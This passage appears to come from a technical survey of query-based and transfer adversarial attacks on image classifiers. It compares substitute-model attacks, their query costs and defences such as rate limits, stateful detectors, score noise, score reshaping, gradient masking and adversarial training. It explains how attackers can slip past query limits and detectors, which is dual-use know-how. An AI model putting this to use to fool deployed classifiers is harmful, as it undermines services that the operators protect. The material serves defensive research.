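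| The target's own 50,000 training pictures | 111 | 14 | 0.2% |

With 2,000 pictures and no units switched off, the failure rate was 9.6 per cent, so the substitutes' ordinary gradients alone did not cover enough directions.

### Training the substitute during the attack

In the attacks described so far, the substitute stays fixed. QueryNet, from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, starts with three untrained substitutes and improves them with every round of answers:

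1. Each substitute proposes a changed picture by taking a gradient sign step. Square Attack and a variant of it propose others.
2. The substitutes predict which proposal will do best, and the attacker submits only that one.
3. The attacker keeps the change if it lowers the target's margin.
4. The attacker retrains the substitutes on all the answers so far, and adjusts their architectures as well as their weights.

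The attacker works on many pictures at once, so the classifier's answers for one picture also improve the attacks on the others. The table compares the mean number of queries per successful attack.

| Target and budget | Square Attack | QueryNet | QueryNet with pretrained substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 16/255 per component | 53 | 16 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, length 3 | 70 | 9.5 | not tested |
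| Inception v3, 0.05 per component | 132 | 123 | 75 |
| Inception v3, length 5 | 529 | 519 | 264 |

On 10,000 small images, QueryNet saved 70 to 86 per cent of the queries. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it saved almost none against Inception v3 unless the substitutes had already been trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained the ImageNet substitutes only once, to limit computation, so these results may understate what the method can do.

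A substitute doesn't always make up for a slower search. In the same tests, Subspace Attack took a mean of 1,395 queries on Inception v3 at a length of 5, compared with 529 for Square Attack, which uses no substitute. These tests accepted only images with whole pixel values, which hurts attacks that measure tiny differences. Rounding raised the mean for LeBA, another attack that trains a substitute, from 121 to 539 queries.

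Ma, Chen and Yong's Simulator learns to imitate targets in general before it imitates a particular one. They ran the bandit attack on 14 other networks and recorded the queries and answers. They then trained the Simulator to adapt to the first 50 pairs of queries in a recording and predict the answers to the next 50. A real attack queries the target for the first ten steps and then only at every fifth step, with the Simulator answering the rest.

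Across four CIFAR-10 classifiers and two kinds of budget, the Simulator used 23 to 55 per cent fewer queries than the bandit attack, far short of the "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's abstract. Training the Simulator contributed little to the saving. On one classifier, the bandit attack needed 151 queries, a Simulator with random starting weights needed 105, and the trained Simulator needed 92. Part of the saving may come simply from moving the picture several steps between queries.

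### What "Contract and Conquer" guarantees

None of these methods promises to find an adversarial example. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that their attack finds one within a fixed number of rounds, under certain assumptions. For each picture they want the target to misclassify, they proceed as follows:

1. From 10,000 other pictures, they pick the 299 closest to the original and query the target with all 300.
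2. They train a substitute, a ResNet-18, on the answers.
3. They attack the substitute within the perturbation budget and submit the result to the target.
4. If the target still answers correctly, they add the failed attempt to the training set, restrict the next attempt to a smaller region around it, and return to step 2.

The region's radius is $t$ times the distance between the last two attempts, with $t=0.99$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the budget per component, and let $G$ limit how fast the substitute's scores can change. At every training point, the substitute must agree with the target, and its highest score must exceed the next by more than $2c$. The guaranteed number of rounds is then about

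$$\frac{\ln(\varepsilon G/c)}{\ln(1/t)} .$$

The proof uses the fact that successive attempts get closer together. Once two successive attempts are less than $c/G$ apart, the substitute must give both the same label. The substitute misclassifies the new attempt, because the attack on the substitute succeeded, so it must also misclassify the previous one. But the substitute agrees with the target on the previous attempt, so the target must have misclassified it too, and the attack on the target would already have stopped.

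The theorem depends on the attacker being able to fool the substitute in every round. If the target has no adversarial example within the budget, this assumption must eventually fail, because the substitute will classify every point near the last attempt correctly. The attacker will therefore either fool the target or reach a round in which they can't fool the substitute. They can check whether the assumption holds as the attack proceeds, but not beforehand.

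The guarantee also usually requires more rounds than the query limit allows. The ImageNet tests allowed 500 queries, which leaves 200 after the first 300. At one query per round, the guarantee takes effect within 200 rounds only if $c/G$ is at least 0.017. A ratio that large would mean that no change to the original picture smaller than about 4/255 per component could fool the substitute, and ordinary ImageNet networks seldom meet that condition. In practice the attack makes ten attempts per round, so even fewer rounds fit within the limit.

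The attack nevertheless succeeded on all 100 ImageNet pictures, with a mean of 488 queries against a ResNet-50 that returned only labels. That number is practical for a label attack, but the changes to the pictures were large. The largest change to any component reportedly averaged 0.153, though the tables also list Square Attack's limit of 32/255 as 0.250, about twice its actual value. If all the reported changes are doubled in this way, the true average is about 20/255, still above the usual limit of 16/255. The best competing label attack needed changes about 18 per cent larger and slightly more queries.

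With score access, the substitute attack looks much less practical. Chistyakova and Pautov report that Square Attack succeeded on 26 per cent of pictures against a vision transformer. In their 2026 tests, Javeri and colleagues found a 97.9 per cent success rate against a transformer of the same type, with a smaller perturbation budget but up to 1,000 queries. The higher query limit probably can't explain such a large gap, since Square Attack usually needed far fewer than 1,000 queries when it succeeded in those tests. To attack a single picture with a substitute, the attacker also has to retrain a network after every failed round.

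### When a substitute pays for itself

If training a substitute costs $N$ queries, and an attack takes $q_0$ queries per picture without it and $q_1$ with it, the substitute pays for itself once the number of pictures $M$ satisfies

$$M>\frac{N}{q_0-q_1}.$$

The simplest way to use a substitute is to submit a transferred example first and search only if it fails. With a transfer rate of $r$, this takes an average of $q_1=1+(1-r)q_0$ queries and saves $rq_0-1$. The actual saving is probably somewhat smaller, because pictures on which transfer fails may also need longer searches. However, a failed example can still be a good starting point for the search.

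Papernot and colleagues used about 6,400 queries to train a substitute from hand-drawn digits, and its transfer rate was 79 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.3. In the QueryNet tests, Square Attack needed a mean of 50 queries against one digit classifier at the same budget. If both figures applied to the same target, the substitute would save about 38 queries per digit and make up for its training queries after about 170 digits. If the target returned only labels and a direct search took 2,000 queries per digit, it would make up for them after five.

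Copying a target without any training pictures is much harder to justify as a way to save queries. Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, while Square Attack needed a mean of 112 queries per picture in the 2026 tests. Even if every example made on the copy fooled the target on the first try, the attacker would have to attack about 180,000 pictures before the copy saved any queries.

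An attacker who downloads a substitute uses no queries to train it, so it can save queries from the first picture attacked. But someone had to collect its training data, and *Back in Black* points out that the substitute in the prior-guided method learned from the same data as the target. An attacker targeting a private classifier may have to label their own pictures. At the price Shafran and colleagues estimated, labelling the 2,000 pictures used in Subspace Attack would cost up to $80. The substitute trained on them saved 321 queries per attack, worth about 48 cents at Google's 2019 price, so it would also pay for itself after about 170 attacks.

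Computation can cost more than the queries it saves. Training the Simulator took 72 hours on one graphics processor and saved 13 queries per picture compared with random starting weights. Those queries would cost about 2 cents at the same price. If an hour of computing costs a dollar, the attacker would need to attack about 3,700 pictures to recover the cost of training. QueryNet took 1.6 to 7.2 hours for 10,000 small pictures, or at most 2.6 seconds each. It needs no separate training queries, but an attacker with only one picture would have too few answers to train its substitutes.

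## Does limiting or watching queries protect a classifier?

A company that runs a classifier can make attacks harder by returning less information, accepting fewer queries, looking for suspicious ones or distorting the scores. These measures all target attackers who have to send many queries.

### Fewer scores and fewer queries

The simplest measure is to return only the winning class. This hides the small differences in score that ZOO, NES and Square Attack measure, and by 2020 it meant that an attack needed roughly ten times as many queries. It also takes confidence scores away from honest users, and Javeri and colleagues point out that some services have to provide them.

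A rate limit caps the number of queries a customer can send in a given time. HopSkipJump needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries on an undefended classifier, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. At 1,000 queries a day, it would take about three weeks per picture. But Square Attack needed a mean of 134 queries per success on a ResNet-50 in 2026, so under the same limit it could fool the classifier on about seven pictures a day. A limit low enough to stop it would also inconvenience many ordinary customers, and an attacker may have several accounts.

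### Stateful detection

A query attack usually sends many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful detection* keeps a record of past queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to them. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into short runs of pixels and computes a code for each run. Pictures that share many codes are probably near-copies. Blacklight compares queries from all users, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it.

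Honest users also send similar pictures, such as frames from a security camera. The soft-label study, from June 2026, therefore adds a second test. Its detector first groups similar queries, using secret random numbers in the rounding so that attackers can't easily predict which pictures will match. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector examines the probability each query received for the class predicted for the group's first picture. This probability tends to drift in an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The detector raises an alarm if a standard test for serial correlation gives a p-value below 0.025. A defender can run this test even when the service returns only labels.

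The researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among ordinary pictures and camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks, including HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned by the researchers | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
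| Similarity and soft labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The false-alarm rate for the Boundary Attack was 9 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 6 per cent as the highest rate, but that figure is an average. Even 6 per cent is high for a busy service. If one query in a thousand came from an attacker, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every real one. The rate might be lower in practice, because camera frames made up more than a quarter of the ordinary queries in the test.

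The detector took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is early enough to interrupt most label attacks. Square Attack can be faster. In 2019 it needed a median of 24 queries on Inception v3, so many of its searches might finish before the detector identifies them.

Informed attackers have evaded earlier detectors, including Blacklight. The researchers tested such an attacker against their similarity check alone, with 20 pictures from each data set, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. They did not test an attacker who tries to disguise the drift in the scores. The detector might also miss an attacker who trains a substitute on varied public photographs, because those queries need not resemble one another.

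### Noise in the scores

A defender can add a little random noise to every score. Suppose the score changes at a rate $s$ along a direction $u$ of length 1, and the noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who takes a finite difference with step $h$ then measures

$$\frac{\big[L(x+hu)+\eta_1\big]-\big[L(x-hu)+\eta_2\big]}{2h}\;\approx\; s+\frac{\eta_1-\eta_2}{2h}.$$

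The true difference in score is $2hs$, and the noise in that difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{2h|s|}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}=\frac{\sqrt2\,h|s|}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging $n$ repeated measurements multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt n$, so the attacker needs about $\sigma^2/(2h^2s^2)$ measurements to raise it to 1. The table uses $s=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$.

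| Step $h$ | True difference in score | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs of queries for a ratio of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 1 |

Ordinary users would hardly notice this noise, since it almost never changes the predicted class when the top class leads by 0.1. An attacker who uses ZOO's step of 0.0001 would need 10,000 queries to measure a slope that takes two queries without the noise.

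In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) tested noise of this size on 100 ImageNet pictures. The noise reduced the success rate of NES from 100 to 73 per cent and that of the bandit attack from 92 to 58 per cent. With ten times the standard deviation, the rates fell to 2 and 7 per cent, and ZOO's fell from 69 to at most 3 per cent. ZOO is especially sensitive to noise because it changes one component at a time. NES changes every component at once, so its typical difference in score is about $\sqrt d$ times as large for the same $h$.

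Park and colleagues also let the attacker average repeated answers, but they only doubled the query limit, whereas the example above requires thousands of repeats. ZOO still failed in its usual form. With a different optimisation method, averaging let it succeed on digits and CIFAR-10, so the earlier failure was partly due to the attacker's settings.

An attacker can instead take larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add the noise to the picture before classifying it, and show that the ratio of the defender's noise $\nu$ to the attacker's step $\mu$ matters most. Their upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to

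$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Noise equal to the step raises this bound about sixfold compared with no noise. But *Dashed Line Defense* points out that an upper bound doesn't prove an attack needs more queries, and in Qin and colleagues' tests NES almost never failed when the noise and the step were both 0.01. A larger step also makes the slope estimate less accurate. When Qin and colleagues raised the step from 0.01 to 0.05, NES's failure rate on ImageNet rose from 5.1 to 22.8 per cent.

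Input noise can also disrupt attacks that use only labels. These attacks work close to the decision boundary, where even slight noise can change the answer, as *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains. The same effect lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, by 1 point in Javeri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. In those tests, input noise reduced the bandit attack's success rate from 98.0 to 41.5 per cent, but Square Attack's only from 99.4 to 80.5 per cent. Square Attack makes large changes, which probably shift the score more than the noise does.

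### Reshaped scores

Random noise averages out, so two defences from 2026 distort the scores in a fixed way. Both keep the same winning class, so they lose no accuracy.

*Dashed Line Defense*, from February, changes the margin between the two highest raw scores. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If the true margin lies a distance $m$ above the start $B$ of its interval, the attacker sees

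$$\begin{cases}B+h\tau+(1-h)m & \text{if } m \text{ falls in one of many narrow strips},\\ B+h\tau-hm & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here the constant $h$ is set to 0.3 and $\tau$ to 6. As an attack makes progress, the visible margin falls inside the strips and rises between them. An attacker who sees it fall can't tell whether the true margin has also fallen. The distortion can reach 6 units, enough to change the odds between the top two classes about 400-fold, so users can no longer rely on the confidence scores.

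Gradient confusion, which Javeri and colleagues published in October, adjusts the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer points as far as possible from the true one. Each answer takes about 15 per cent longer as a result. The table shows Square Attack's success rate when each component can change by at most 0.05.

| Defence | Classifier | Query limit | Undefended | Defended | Best informed attack |
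|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Dashed Line Defense | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 2,500 | 84.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Gradient confusion | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 99.4% | 30.7% | not reported |
| Gradient confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% (type of budget not stated) |

With a Euclidean budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, gradient confusion lowered the success rate further, from 87.8 to 4.2 per cent.

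The tests of Dashed Line Defense with informed attackers are less reassuring than they look. The tactic that did best against it on the WideResNet fooled the same network on only 41.9 per cent of pictures when the network had no defence. A stronger tactic may exist, and informed attackers have already beaten earlier defences that reshape scores. The paper proves that an ordinary search rarely succeeds even with unlimited queries, but the proof assumes that each step changes the margin only slightly, which may not hold for Square Attack's large early squares. The randomised defence that Głuch and Urbanke analysed has a weaker guarantee, but it covers every label attack.

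One of the two informed tactics used against gradient confusion averaged repeated answers, which can't help when the defence always gives the same answer to the same query. If the budget was per component, both tactics did worse than ordinary Square Attack, so their results are weak evidence of how well an attacker could do with a method designed for this defence.

It is also unclear why gradient confusion works so well. During attacks on CIFAR-10, the visible gradient differed from the true one by an average of only 25 to 28 degrees, a cosine of about 0.9. An attacker who followed it with small steps would still get about nine tenths of the possible increase in loss. For a random search, the researchers' theorem guarantees wrong decisions on at most about 15 per cent of steps at such angles. The size of the distortion may matter more. On ImageNet the defence moved an average of 29 percentage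 points of probability between classes, more than any of the four other defences for which Javeri and colleagues report this figure.

### Attacks that need only one query

An attacker who computes a perturbation entirely on a substitute model may need to send the target only the finished picture. A rate limit allows that single query, and a stateful detector has no near-copies to compare it with. Distorting the classifier's scores doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't use them. It also leaves the decision boundary in place, so a picture that fooled the undefended classifier still fools the defended one.

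If the attacker downloads the substitute or trains it on their own labelled data, there are no earlier queries to detect either. Training it on the target's answers does take queries, but the attacker needs only the labels. At 1,000 queries a day, the 6,400 queries used to train the substitute from hand-drawn digits would take about a week, after which the attacker could make any number of adversarial examples. Limiting or watching queries still helps when a transferred picture fails and the attacker has to query the target to search for one that works.

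### Gradient masking

Some defences act on the gradient inside the classifier. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, use the term *gradient masking* for techniques that deny the attacker a useful gradient, even one with full access. A two-class network shows how this can happen without making the classifier any more robust. Let the probability of the correct class be

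$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,z(x)}},\qquad \nabla_xp=k\,p(1-p)\,\nabla_xz .$$

Changing $k$ does not move the decision boundary, $z(x)=0$, so every picture keeps its label. But for a picture with $z=1$, the factor $k\,p(1-p)$ falls from about 0.2 when $k=1$ to about $10^{-20}$ when $k=50$. With the larger $k$, a computer will usually round $p$ to 1 and the gradient to zero, so gradient attacks stall and finite differences show no change. A substitute trained on the labels can still learn the same boundary and have a usable gradient.

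Papernot and colleagues beat defensive distillation this way. Hashemi and colleagues note that an independent study also beat it, using examples that a separate model misclassified with high confidence.

Park and colleagues' experiments seem to include an unintended case. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with heavy noise on its raw scores, which pushes the scores of different classes far apart. Under a standard full-access attack, the network kept 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.0 per cent for an adversarially trained one. When the attacker switched to a loss based on the difference between raw scores, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

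Transfer attacks can expose gradient masking. Someone with full access to the classifier could also submit the transferred picture, so their best attack is at least as strong as a transfer attack. If a direct attack does worse than a transfer attack, gradient masking is probably the cause. This happened with Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier trained on changes of 0.15 per pixel.

### Adversarial training

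Adversarial training can move the decision boundary itself. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In practice, training has to approximate the maximum with the network's own gradient. If the approximation takes only one step, the network can reduce its training loss by masking that gradient, without becoming more robust.

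Ensemble adversarial training takes its perturbations from other, fixed models instead. The network can't weaken these perturbations by flattening its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify the altered pictures correctly. Hashemi and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues greatly improved resistance to transferred attacks by adding examples from a few such models. But a newer transformation attack fooled networks trained this way most of the time.

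When adversarial training moves the boundary further away, it makes both kinds of attack harder. For the ResNet-50 food classifier at 64 pixels a side, it moved the boundary almost five times as far away. In the linear model, a transferred perturbation of fixed length would then need almost five times the gradient alignment, and a query attack would need about 23 times as many directions.

Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. In Park and colleagues' tests, it lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3 to 86.3 per cent, and an attack with full access to the network still fooled it more often than not. A defender can combine adversarial training with measures against queries. Qin and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs of an adversarially trained network improved its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1 per cent, while maintaining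 its accuracy on unaltered pictures.
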